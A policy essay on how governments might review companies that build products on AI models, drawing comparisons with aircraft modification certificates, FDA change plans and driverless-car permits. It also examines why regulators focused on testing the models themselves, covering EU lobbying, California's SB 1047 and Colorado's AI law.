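In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg propose moving oversight to the *orchestration layer*, the software that coordinates several agents and their tools, because they argue that interactions between agents create new risks there. The integrator usually builds or chooses this layer, so the proposal would give integrators more responsibility than the one-third rule does. It would also cover the permissions and connections that the Act now leaves largely to companies. Regulators would still need to decide which of the many thousands of orchestrated products to examine, and the Act's existing list of uses would exclude most office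 agents.

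## How regulators of aircraft, medical devices and driverless cars review changes and settings

The EU's rule on substantial modification is new, and most companies will apply it to themselves. Aviation has a much older rule of this kind, and a public authority checks the result. A company that wants to fit new equipment to a certified airliner must show that the altered aircraft is still safe, even if another company designed and built it. Regulators of medical devices can approve some changes before a company makes them, and permits for driverless cars limit where and when a car may drive itself.

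### Altering a certified aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a *type certificate* for the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller that meets its safety standards. eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, rules that date from 1964, require a company that makes a major change to someone else's certified design to apply for a *supplemental type certificate*. The original maker can choose between a supplemental certificate and an amendment to its own. The aircraft maker is like the developer of an AI model, and the company altering the aircraft is like the integrator.

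Whether a change to an aircraft is major depends on its effects. The FAA's *Guide for Obtaining a Supplemental Type Certificate* (2007) defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. The applicant initially classifies the change as minor or major. If a change is so extensive that almost everything needs checking again, the company must apply for a new type certificate. The EU's one-third rule for modified AI models instead measures how much computing a change used, regardless of its effects.

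The guide describes one acceptable route to approval:

1. The company discusses the design with the FAA, preferably before altering an aircraft, and submits an application and a certification plan.
2. The two sides settle which requirements apply. They start with those for the original aircraft and may add newer ones for the areas that the change affects.
3. The company submits drawings, calculations and test results to show that the altered aircraft meets the requirements.
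4. The company inspects its own parts and installation against the drawings. FAA inspectors verify this work and do their own inspection.
5. The company tests the parts, then the complete installation on the ground and in flight where necessary.
6. The company writes maintenance instructions and, if the change affects how pilots fly the aircraft, a supplement to the flight manual.
7. The company plans how it will study data from aircraft in service, report serious problems and correct them.

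The applicant must show that the change, and the parts of the aircraft it affects, meet the requirements, but doesn't have to repeat the original certification. A supplemental certificate legally consists of the original type certificate and the FAA's approval of the change. A review of the accountants' email assistant could work the same way. The examiner would rely on the developer's tests of whether the model can help with a cyberattack, and would look at the client folders, the mail server and the fine-tuned weights.

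The FAA also delegates much of this work. It encourages applicants to use people it has authorised to approve data, inspect parts and witness tests, and some authorised organisations can issue the certificates themselves.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, also checks the applicant. A company normally needs the agency's approval as a design organisation before it can get a supplemental certificate, though simpler changes, such as a new seating layout, can often follow an easier procedure. The certificate covers only the configurations in which the company showed that its change was safe, so it excludes any that the agency certifies later. It has no expiry date, but the agency can revoke it.

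### Getting data from the original maker

A company altering an aircraft often needs information that only the original maker has. Under EU rules, the company can prepare all the data itself or reach an arrangement with the maker. Under an arrangement, the maker must state that it has no technical objection to the change and agree to help keep the altered aircraft airworthy.

The EU rules do not guarantee access to that data. According to EASA's *When a Type Certificate holder refuses to share the pre mod approval*, a company whose request the maker has refused must still assess how its change interacts with the existing design, and in some cases it has no alternative to a commercial agreement with the maker. The FAA similarly protects companies that make alterations. It treats the drawings and data behind a supplemental certificate as the holder's property and won't release them without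 the holder's permission, according to its *Supplemental Type Certificates*.

British financial companies described the same problem with AI suppliers. Integrators are probably in a weaker position than aircraft modifiers, because an engineer can open up an aircraft and measure it, but an integrator that rents a hosted model can only send it questions.

### Swissair 111 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Reviewers can approve a bad alteration if they work from a wrong description of it. Swissair Flight 111, an MD-11, crashed in September 1998 after a fire on board. Another company had fitted the aircraft with an entertainment system under a supplemental certificate. In October, four FAA specialists spent about four hours on the technical data and concluded that the installation complied with the rules, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Supporting technical information A98H0003*.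 They wrongly believed the system drew its power from the cabin's electrical supply. The FAA corrected the mistake in November and began a special review that lasted until late January.

The FAA eventually concluded that the company had installed the system without considering how the aircraft's electrical system was designed to work, according to FlightGlobal's *Swissair crash*. Investigators checked 15 other Swissair MD-11s and found the system wired differently on four of them, CBS News reported, so even a correct set of drawings would not have described every aircraft. The case shows that a reviewer has to look at the real connections, which matters just as much for a product like Copilot. It doesn't show that a poor approval caused the crash, because the Canadian investigators stopped short of blaming the system's wiring for the fire, according to Aviation Week's *Swissair 111 Probe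 Ends; Safety Benefits Just Beginning*.

The FAA can also act after it has approved a change. In 2001 it found that pilots might be unable to cut the power to the entertainment system on Boeing 767-300s altered under one supplemental certificate. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 767–300 Series Airplanes Modified by Supplemental Type Certificate* (2001) ordered changes to the circuits on all of them. The FAA could identify these aircraft by the certificate number. Few AI regulators could trace affected products this way today, because they have no list of the products that contain a given model. China's registration list comes closest to such a list.

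The Boeing 737 MAX was a change to an earlier Boeing design, so the FAA approved it through an amended certificate under its rule for changed products. After two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), this Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the process for changed products. It also found that the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes, how systems interact, or how pilots respond.

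One of those changes was MCAS, a flight control function. Boeing designed it for high-speed turns, then modified it for use at low speed, and it went from relatively mild to much more aggressive. The review's chairman, Christopher Hart, asked whether the consequences went unnoticed partly because of poor communication. The review recommended that regulators assess how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, in as much depth as the effect warrants.

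AI products need the same treatment, since an integrator may add the connections that made EchoLeak possible one at a time.

Aviation is still working out how to review design changes. On 8 July 2026 an advisory committee, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, gave the FAA 28 more recommendations in its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026). Many concern definitions, including those of "significant change" and "affected area". The committee wants applicants to keep re-checking which areas a change affects as the design develops, and to count earlier changes when they judge whether a new one is significant. An AI regulator should expect to spend years on the same questions.

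### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

Applying separately for each major change would be slow for a company that retrains its software often. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can therefore approve changes to an AI device in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. For example, a company that makes software for reading X-rays might get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners as long as its accuracy stays above an agreed level. The FDA then reviews the plan once instead of reviewing every retrained version. The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for systems that keep learning after sale.

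Medicines regulators in the EU and the UK instead sort changes by risk. Williams and colleagues explain that a company can make a minor change to a licensed drug by notifying the regulator, but needs approval before making a major change that could affect the drug's safety, quality or effectiveness. A company that wants to sell a generic copy must show that the copy is equivalent to the original. Williams and colleagues suggest that integrators could similarly show that a modified model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original. A model like the one trained on fish recipes would probably still pass such a test.

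Some FDA guidance depends on how people use the software. Under the agency's guidance on software that supports clinical decisions, the question is whether a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software, according to *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026). A reviewer could ask this as easily about a product built on a rented general-purpose model as about one with its own model, though the answer would often be harder to establish for the rented model.

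The AI Now Institute considered FDA drug approval as a template for AI and thinks this kind of approval suits particular uses much better than general-purpose models. For a drug, the agency and the manufacturer agree on *end points*, measurable outcomes that show whether the drug works for a certain disease. Nobody can choose end points for a general-purpose model, because nobody knows all its uses. The institute still wants developers to document their models so that someone can evaluate the products built on them. It notes that the FDA already regulates suppliers of drug components to some extent, through documents called drug master files, but concentrates its enforcement on the finished drug.

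The FDA's record is weaker once a product is on sale. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of documents for 692 AI devices the agency had approved. Only 62 of them (9%) included a prospective study to monitor the device on the market. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA has much less power over drug companies after approval than before it. Change control plans depend on monitoring after approval, because it shows whether a company has kept to the plan agreed in advance.

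### Roads, speeds and weather for driverless cars

A permit for a driverless car specifies the roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive itself. Engineers call these conditions the *operational design domain*. A car might be allowed to drive itself on city streets below a certain speed in dry weather, but not on a motorway in fog. Even with the same software, it would need new evidence and a wider permit before it could use the motorway.

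The evidence usually takes the form of a *safety case*, which McDermid and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. To build one, engineers start from a known danger, such as a car failing to brake, and trace back the combinations of faults that could cause it. They also work out how the failure of each part would affect the whole car. Engineers of driverless cars must also ask whether the car is safe when every part works as intended, since a working camera can still misread an unusual scene. In many industries the developer does most of this work and an independent party checks it, with more independence where more people could be hurt.

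According to Konrad and colleagues, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In January 2025 it also proposed a voluntary national programme for reviewing some driverless vehicles.

An integrator could write an operational design domain that limits the email assistant to answering existing clients, in English, about the current tax year. An ordinary program can check whether a sender is on the client list, but it takes judgement to tell whether a rambling email is really about an old tax return. If the model makes that judgement, enforcing the limit depends on the model it is meant to restrict.

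### Authorisation tied to a specific use

Konrad and colleagues argue that authorities should authorise a particular use of an AI system rather than a model in general. They mainly oppose the idea that nobody should deploy an AI system in sensitive fields such as health care, credit, employment and criminal justice until researchers can explain its inner workings. They point out that hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think. Surgeons have passed examinations and work within a defined role, other people monitor their results, and they can lose their licence.

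Their other main argument is that an AI system's ability is uneven. They cite a field experiment in which consultants who used AI did better on many tasks, but were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct answer on one complex task beyond the AI's ability. A general approval would also cover tasks the AI does badly, and a general ban would lose the benefits on tasks it does well.

They propose six conditions, each of which answers a particular problem. They also rated how well existing rules in several fields meet the conditions.

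| Condition | Problem it addresses | Medicine | Driverless systems and critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited to a stated use | Ability varies between similar tasks | High | Medium |
| Independently checkable | A company's own evidence may be incomplete or biased | High | Medium |
| Monitored | Performance can change after release | Low | High |
| Accountable | Someone has to answer for harm | High | Medium |
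| Open to challenge | Affected people notice errors that evaluators miss | Medium | Low |
| Revocable | New evidence should change the decision | Medium | Medium |

An authority would score each deployment 1 or 0 on every condition, and the lowest score would decide the result:

$$\text{VC}_{\min}(d) = \min_i v_i(d)$$

Here $d$ is the deployment and $v_i(d)$ is its score on condition $i$. A single zero blocks authorisation, so excellent test results can't make up for having no monitoring. Scoring one on all six conditions only allows the authority to consider the deployment.

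The ratings in the table are the researchers' own judgements, presented as an illustration. The rule is also much stricter than current practice. Konrad and colleagues accept that a lack of monitoring would by itself block authorisation, which could affect 630 of the 692 devices on the 2024 figures. Some of those devices may have been monitored in other ways, since the review looked for prospective studies. Patients would lose useful devices if the FDA immediately applied the rule to existing ones, but it could reasonably apply the rule to new devices.

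Independent checking also requires someone who can do it. Konrad and colleagues accept that some uses have no plausible way of verifying the output, and they would not let AI act alone in those cases. They answer the objection that open models make any such restriction unenforceable by arguing that the duties should fall on whoever builds the model into a consequential product, though they concede that enforcement would be harder.

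The condition on revocation is the most practical for a regulator. Under it, a company writes down in advance which events would restrict or end the deployment, who decides, and how quickly they must act. OpenAI gave its staff a similar rule after the Hugging Face break-in.

### How far the comparison holds

Aircraft and medical devices have defined purposes, and general-purpose models don't. This is a strong objection to certifying a model the way regulators certify aircraft, but a weaker one to certifying a product built on a model. An assistant that only handles accountants' mail has a purpose about as clear as that of an aircraft's entertainment system, but an agent sold for any office task has no such clear purpose.

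Failures are also easier to count in aviation. Hart's letter gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Some AI failures, such as an email sent to the wrong client, are just as easy to count, but poor tax advice may go unnoticed for years, and experts may disagree about whether it was poor.

Even countable failures take time to measure. If an assistant sends $n$ messages without a mistake, the highest failure rate $p$ still consistent with that record, at the usual 95% confidence, solves

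$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that fewer than one message in 10,000 goes to the wrong client, the integrator needs about 30,000 messages in a row without a mistake. A practice that sends 200 messages a day would need 150 days. If the developer updated the model every week, each version would send only 1,400 messages at that practice, enough to show an error rate below about one in 470. An integrator could collect 30,000 messages in three days by pooling 50 such practices, but only if all 50 used the same configuration.

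Another difference is the number of companies. Any company or individual can apply to alter an aircraft, but the FAA assigns a team to each project and warns applicants that they may have to wait. Regulators could not give that much attention to each of the many thousands of organisations that build on AI models. They could delegate reviews, as the FAA does, but they would then have to supervise the delegates. After the Swissair crash, the FAA had to review both the work of the company behind the entertainment system's certificate and its own oversight of that company.

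The hardest difference, which British financial companies raised, is that a supplier can change the model inside a finished product, whereas an aircraft in service keeps its wing when the manufacturer redesigns it. Under EASA's principle that a certificate excludes later configurations, each new version of the model would end the approval. A change control plan would help only partly, because an integrator, unlike a device maker planning its own changes, can't describe changes that its supplier hasn't announced. The plan would instead have to set out the tests that any new version must pass before it reaches customers.

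An integrator could instead keep using the version that the regulator reviewed, if the developer allows it. The integrator would keep that version's flaws, including any that the developer has since fixed in newer versions, and the developer may eventually stop running the reviewed version.

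## Why governments turned to model testing first

Aviation authorities routinely review one company's changes to another company's aircraft. The American and British bodies that test AI models do nothing similar for the products built on them. Governments had considered those products, however. The EU's first plan for regulating AI was mostly about how people use it, and several of the largest AI companies wanted to keep that focus.

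### The EU's early focus on uses

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that put most of its duties on high-risk AI and defined high risk by use and context. A general-purpose model has no single use, so its developer would have escaped nearly all the duties. Under the original Article 28, a developer would have become responsible only if it significantly modified or adapted a system for a high-risk use (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, 2023). Those duties would have fallen on integrators, such as a software company that turned a model into a hiring tool.

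In August 2021 the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2021) called the focus on high-risk uses "the right approach". Other businesses were less sure that the proposal protected model developers. The *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021), which the Polish business association ZPP published that October, objects that the main burden would fall on providers, including companies that offer general-purpose models for use in other people's software. It gives the example of a public deepfake detection tool that a police force starts to use. The tool's maker often wouldn't know that the police were using it and couldn't meet the duties that this use created.

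In 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, added language on general-purpose AI to the draft. OpenAI responded that September with a white paper for EU officials, in which it said that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself", though customers could use it in high-risk ways. The company described what was in effect its own private review of integrators. It would not support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it might support a tool that suggested wording for a job advertisement if a person checked the text. OpenAI could enforce such rules because customers reached the model through its servers.

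The white paper also criticised a clause that would have exempted developers who ruled out high-risk uses, unless they had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. OpenAI argued that this would reward developers for not looking for misuse. It proposed exempting developers if they ruled out such uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable measures against it. The criticism is fair, but OpenAI's alternative would also have kept the company outside the high-risk rules.

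*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed the white paper to the public. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*, Microsoft and Google had already argued that strict rules should apply only to companies that explicitly use AI for high-risk purposes, not to those that build general-purpose systems.

### The case against regulating only applications

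Mozilla (2022) warned that the EU proposals could leave compliance to small companies while relieving some of the world's largest companies of responsibility for what they had built. In April 2023 Gebru and colleagues made this argument more fully. According to the AI Now Institute, which helped lead the work, more than 50 institutions and individuals signed it.

Gebru and colleagues argued that some harms originate in a developer's choice of data and design, so an integrator inherits them. A model may produce hate speech or repeat phone numbers and medical documents from its training data. Integrators usually can't examine that data or see what the developer failed to test. If only applications were regulated, developers could profit from other companies' products without sharing responsibility for them. Gebru and colleagues also objected to letting developers escape their duties with a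 disclaimer, which they compared to the privacy notices that few people find informative.

The argument about access has held up well. British financial companies made the same complaint about their suppliers two years later. But Gebru and colleagues went too far in saying that the inherited harms can only be addressed in the model itself. An integrator can filter phone numbers out of an assistant's replies. The filter will miss some, but it still reduces the harm.

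They wanted rules for the whole life of a product, including its applications, and warned that narrow benchmark tests could become a "superficial checkbox exercise". Their main examples were discrimination and privacy, which are not what the American centre mainly tests for. So their reasons for regulating developers were quite different from the reasons for the tests that governments went on to run.

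American officials heard similar arguments. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI companies accountable. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), NTIA concluded that both developers and deployers should be accountable, because developers know more about the model while its effects depend on context. One commenter, the Center for Data Innovation, wanted regulators to concentrate on the organisations that operate AI. The centre that now tests models is also part of the Commerce Department, so the department had these arguments for looking at deployment on record.

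### The veto of California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have regulated the developers of the largest models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required them to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to keep the ability to switch off models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm.

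Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that the bill didn't consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Newsom also thought that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security".

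Newsom's veto letter is the clearest statement by a senior American politician of the case for looking at deployment, but it is a weak argument against SB 1047. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophic harm, and someone who wants a model's help with a weapon doesn't need it to be installed in a hospital or a bank. The cost of training a model is a crude guide to that danger, but the setting where it is used is probably a worse one. Newsom's objection is much stronger for everyday harms such as unfair lending, which the bill wasn't written to prevent. Google, Meta and OpenAI had also opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Because the letter gives only Newsom's stated reasons, we can't tell from it how much the companies' opposition mattered.

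After vetoing a bill that he faulted for ignoring deployment, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should proceed. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) still focused mainly on the most capable models, which is how they understood his request. They did recommend a system for reporting harm after release, which existing regulators could use to find gaps in their powers. They also suggested that a rule could apply above a certain number of users instead of a certain amount of computing.

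### Rules for uses without inspections

These documents show that governments wrote laws covering uses of AI, but in the EU and the United States they mostly did not have officials examine the products. Once the EU AI Act's postponed duties begin, companies will check most high-risk systems themselves. US federal agencies test the AI they use under Biden-era guidance that the Trump administration left intact, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. That guidance recommends that different employees build and test a system, but it still leaves each agency to assess its own products.

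China's registration scheme is the main exception, because local officials may test an app before it launches. The voluntary British and Singaporean pilots are smaller exceptions.

### Counting the research on deployment

Research has a similar gap, though its size is uncertain. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. An OpenAI model that classified titles and abstracts helped identify 1,178 of the papers as being about safety and reliability. The companies' work was increasingly about aligning models and testing them before release.

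Only 4% of the companies' papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of the universities' papers (217 of 3,578) dealt with high-risk areas of deployment, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These figures come from a separate keyword search of the titles and abstracts of all the papers on generative AI, with credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions.

The keywords make this a rough measure. For medicine, they were variations on "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician". A study of how patients use a chatbot would not count if it contained none of these words, while a laboratory test on hospital records would count even if no hospital used the model. The true share of research on products in use could be higher or lower than 4%.

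AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, goes further, claiming that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before release. The keyword search doesn't support this. The remaining 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, not of their safety papers, and a paper without the keywords could still be about a product in use. In a more relevant check within the study, Strauss and colleagues had two AI models sort the papers on testing and evaluation, and found that only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with issues after release. Both models left many papers unclassified, so that range is also uncertain.

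Strauss and colleagues partly blame commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publish evidence that its product harms people. But universities don't sell chatbots, and their share was only two percentage points higher. Lack of data explains both results better. Companies keep the records of how people use their products, while outsiders mostly rely on news reports, incident databases and old or heavily summarised collections of conversations.

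Integrators are even harder to study. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely or how well integrators install the safeguards that developers recommend. Anthropic had a privacy-protecting tool for analysing how people used Claude, but at the time it covered only users of Anthropic's own app, not the business customers who built products on the model.

### What NIST's workshops found

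The US testing centre looked into the same problem in 2025, while it was still called CAISI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST in March, covers three online workshops held in April and May 2025. The attendance lists show 33 people from federal agencies at one workshop, 26 outside experts at another, and 157 members of a NIST consortium at the third. That makes 216, although the paper also gives a total of more than 250. About 42 of the 157 described themselves as deployers or distributors of AI, and people could choose more than one role.

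The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others that those papers cited or that participants suggested. Two reviewers sorted the statements from the workshops and papers into themes.

Many of the obstacles they found concern visibility:

- A developer doesn't know how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors this and passes the information on.
- A deployer often can't see what another company's application does with its data.
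- Logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share, and contracts with business customers may also prevent sharing.
- Staff may use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't see.
- No central body collects reports of serious flaws, and companies have little incentive to send them.
- Many open models have no central operator that could monitor their use.

Participants also complained about cost, a shortage of qualified staff and a lack of agreed methods. They said standard tools are hard to build because every use needs its own measurements. For example, a hacking benchmark works on any language model, but a test of whether a refund assistant follows a shop's returns policy works only for that shop.

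The workshops collected opinions, and the organisers took notes but made no recordings. Rao and colleagues don't say how common each obstacle is or which ones matter most, and they list who should do the monitoring as an open question. But their work shows that the centre knew about the limits of pre-release testing. They write that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings that can't account for what happens in actual use.

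In May 2026 the research institute Data & Society used the report to criticize the White House's newly announced plan to test the most advanced models before release. *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* welcomes government oversight as long overdue but objects to relying on a single laboratory check of a few "frontier" models. It calls for measures throughout development and deployment. Early accounts of the plan did not mention audits, studies of the effects of deployed systems, or privacy protections.

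Data & Society was responding to those early accounts, but much of its criticism also applies to the June executive order, which provides for no review of how customers set up the models. One could still defend the order as a first step against a narrow danger, as long as officials don't present it as oversight of AI in general.

### The focus on catastrophic misuse

No government seems to have published an account of why it tested models before products, so every explanation involves some inference. The best documented explanation is that officials were most worried about hacking and weapons. The US centre's remit and the executive order both focus on these dangers, and SB 1047 was also about catastrophes. Testing a model also makes the most sense for these dangers. According to the Knight essay, supporters of this approach argue that one intervention during training or release can reduce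 misuse in every later product.

Strauss and colleagues trace the approach to a philosophy of existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger. They think this philosophy spread from the companies to research centres at Berkeley and Stanford. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their data can't show what persuaded ministers and officials.

Fear of catastrophe explains the testing bodies better than it explains why the EU first turned to models. The British institute grew out of the 2023 summit on AI safety, when that fear was prominent. But the French presidency of the Council proposed rules for general-purpose AI in June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. The Council's reason, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, was that companies might build such technology into systems that become high-risk.

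### A few developers and no power to compel

It is also easier to work with a few developers than with thousands of integrators. The US centre has named agreements with five companies. If a government paid for one review of each of the 18,000 or so organisations on Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, at the £25,000 per place that Britain's financial regulator budgeted for its contractor, the bill would be

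$$18{,}000 \times £25{,}000 = £450 \text{ million}$$

before counting any staff time. These numbers make a strong case against reviewing everyone, but they don't explain why the American centre has reviewed almost no one. It could have started with 15 companies, as the British regulator did. That officials chose developers because there were fewer of them is an inference, though a very reasonable one.

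The testing bodies also depend on volunteers, but the effect on their priorities is uncertain, because a body with no power to compel participation can invite an integrator as easily as a developer. Singapore's organisers had no such power, and they found 17 willing deployers. Developers may have had more to gain than deployers, since government experts could test their models against classified knowledge that private testers lack.

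Staffing is probably another reason governments turned to model testing first. The NIST report on monitoring had eight authors, four of whom had left the agency by the time it came out. Any office that wanted to turn the report's findings into tests of real products would have had to replace those four.

### Developers' influence

The evidence that developers shaped the debate is mixed. They do influence research. The five companies in the study by Strauss and colleagues produced fewer papers than the universities but received about 60% of the citations. Data & Society raised a related concern about policy. A working group on AI oversight reportedly included only government and industry, and Data & Society feared this would formalise cooperation with the companies under evaluation and leave out independent researchers, unions and state regulators.

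However, the companies' documented lobbying was usually against binding rules for models. In Brussels, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google wanted duties to depend on how a model is used, which would have shifted those duties towards integrators and deployers. In California, two of the three opposed SB 1047, as did Meta. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in May 2023 that a government agency should license the most powerful systems. Digital Watch considers OpenAI's lobbying successful because the draft that EU legislators approved in 2023 did not classify general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. OpenAI got what it wanted, but that doesn't prove its white paper was the reason.

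Developers could accept voluntary tests more easily than either kind of law, so their influence may help explain why model testing is voluntary. There is much less evidence that they led governments to focus on models.

### Colorado and the opposition to rules for deployers

Colorado shows how difficult it can be to keep a law on uses of AI. Its 2024 act covered AI in important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and education. According to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026), the act required users of AI to take steps against discrimination, and Governor Jared Polis signed it while expressing "reservations". It was due to take effect in February 2026. Attempts to amend it failed during the 2025 session, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (EPIC, 2026), and legislators later delayed it until 30 June 2026.

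On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a lawsuit continued. Four days later legislators introduced a replacement, which passed by final votes of 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Polis signed it on 14 May, and the duties in the 2024 act never took effect.

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that materially influence decisions about a person's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. Deployers must tell people that such a tool is in use, explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, and offer a meaningful human review on request. The company that makes the tool must describe its known limitations and tell deployers about material updates.

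The duty to announce updates addresses British financial companies' complaint about unseen changes to models. It is less clear whether a laboratory would also have to notify a company that built a decision tool on its model.

Colorado legislators dropped the requirement that companies carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). These assessments were the closest thing in the old law to a review of each deployment, although companies would have conducted their own. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix seems possible.

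There is good evidence that business opposition weakened the law. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and groups worried about costs, and reports the technology industry's concern that companies would avoid the state. One of the new law's sponsors, James Coleman, praised it for being "reasonable for businesses to comply with", according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Opposition came from a model developer, xAI, as well as from businesses that deploy AI. xAI had a legal challenge pending, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that it could delay the new law as well.

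Colorado's experience also doesn't establish that opposition to rules for deployers pushed governments towards testing models, because SB 1047 faced heavy opposition too and never became law. Federal officials began their voluntary tests for other reasons, and those tests have so far required nothing from the banks, landlords and employers who fought over the rules in Colorado.

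## What a government review of integrators would contain

Several existing schemes already do part of the work that a review of integrators would involve.

| Scheme | What triggers a review | Who tests | Can an authority refuse? | How it treats changes | Products covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's app registration | A public app calls a model that has completed filing | The company, and sometimes the local office | Yes, until the company fixes the problem | Altered weights probably require full filing, new instructions usually don't | 955 apps by October 2026 |
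| Britain's AI Live Testing | A financial company volunteers | The company, with the regulator following | No, though the regulator keeps its ordinary powers | The company reports material changes | 15 places |
| Singapore's pilot and sandbox | A company volunteers | An outside testing company | No | There is no approval to renew | 17 in the pilot |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A listed use, or a product under EU safety law | Mostly the provider itself | Rarely before sale, but authorities can withdraw a product later | A substantial modification needs a new assessment | None before December 2027 |
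| US aircraft alterations | A major change to a certified design | The company, with inspectors or delegates checking | Yes | Each major change needs approval | Every major alteration |
| US medical devices with AI | A company wants to sell the device | The maker, with the regulator reviewing its evidence | Yes | The regulator can approve a plan of changes in advance | 692 in a 2024 review |

The aviation scheme fits integrators best, although aircraft makers can't change a finished aircraft remotely the way AI developers can change their models.

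### Rules for integrators, for developers or for neither

Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, compare three options for companies that modify someone else's model. Their broad definition includes fine-tuning, scaffolding and elaborate prompting, but excludes companies that use a model unchanged.

A government could require companies that modify models to register, update the developer's documentation, test the modified model, repair weakened safeguards and report incidents. A regulator could then act against a risky change without waiting for the developer, and would know from registration alone who these companies are. But the regime would grow to cover thousands of companies, many of which might miss faults because they know too little about the underlying model.

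Alternatively, a government could make the original developer responsible for reducing the risks of later changes. The developer might have to test likely modifications, watch for dangerous fine-tuning on its servers, vet customers, leave a safety margin and tell customers which changes are unsafe. Many developers already do some of this, and the regulator would deal with only a few companies. The main weakness is that no developer can foresee every change, and most of these controls fail once the weights are public. Developers might also forbid useful changes or store customers' conversations for long periods to protect themselves. Williams and colleagues also point out that if the law barred only the developer from training on certain data, the developer could set up a subsidiary to do the training.

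The remaining option is to add no new duties and rely on voluntary guidance and liability. Guidance is quick to issue and lets officials try out requirements before making them binding. A small company could cite it when asking a developer for information, but companies can ignore it. Liability covers harms that no rule anticipated, but the injured person has to prove carelessness with little access to the facts. Contracts may also shift the cost from one company to the other.

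If a government does regulate the companies that modify models, it has to decide which ones. Williams and colleagues want criteria that track risk, are easy to measure, are hard to game and don't catch too many companies. All their candidates have weaknesses, including these:

| Criterion | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue or number of employees | Easy to measure | A poor guide to risk |
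| Computing used for the change | Easy to measure | Misses cheap fine-tuning that removes safeguards |
| Type of fine-tuning data, such as data on weapons | Targets some dangerous changes | Hard to separate from ordinary biology or chemistry |
| Gain in the model's abilities | Tracks some risks well | Someone has to make the change and test it first |
| Control of the weights | Targets companies better able to fix problems | Misses changes made through a hosted service |
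| Release for open-ended use | May predict harm | Misses risky products with a narrower release |

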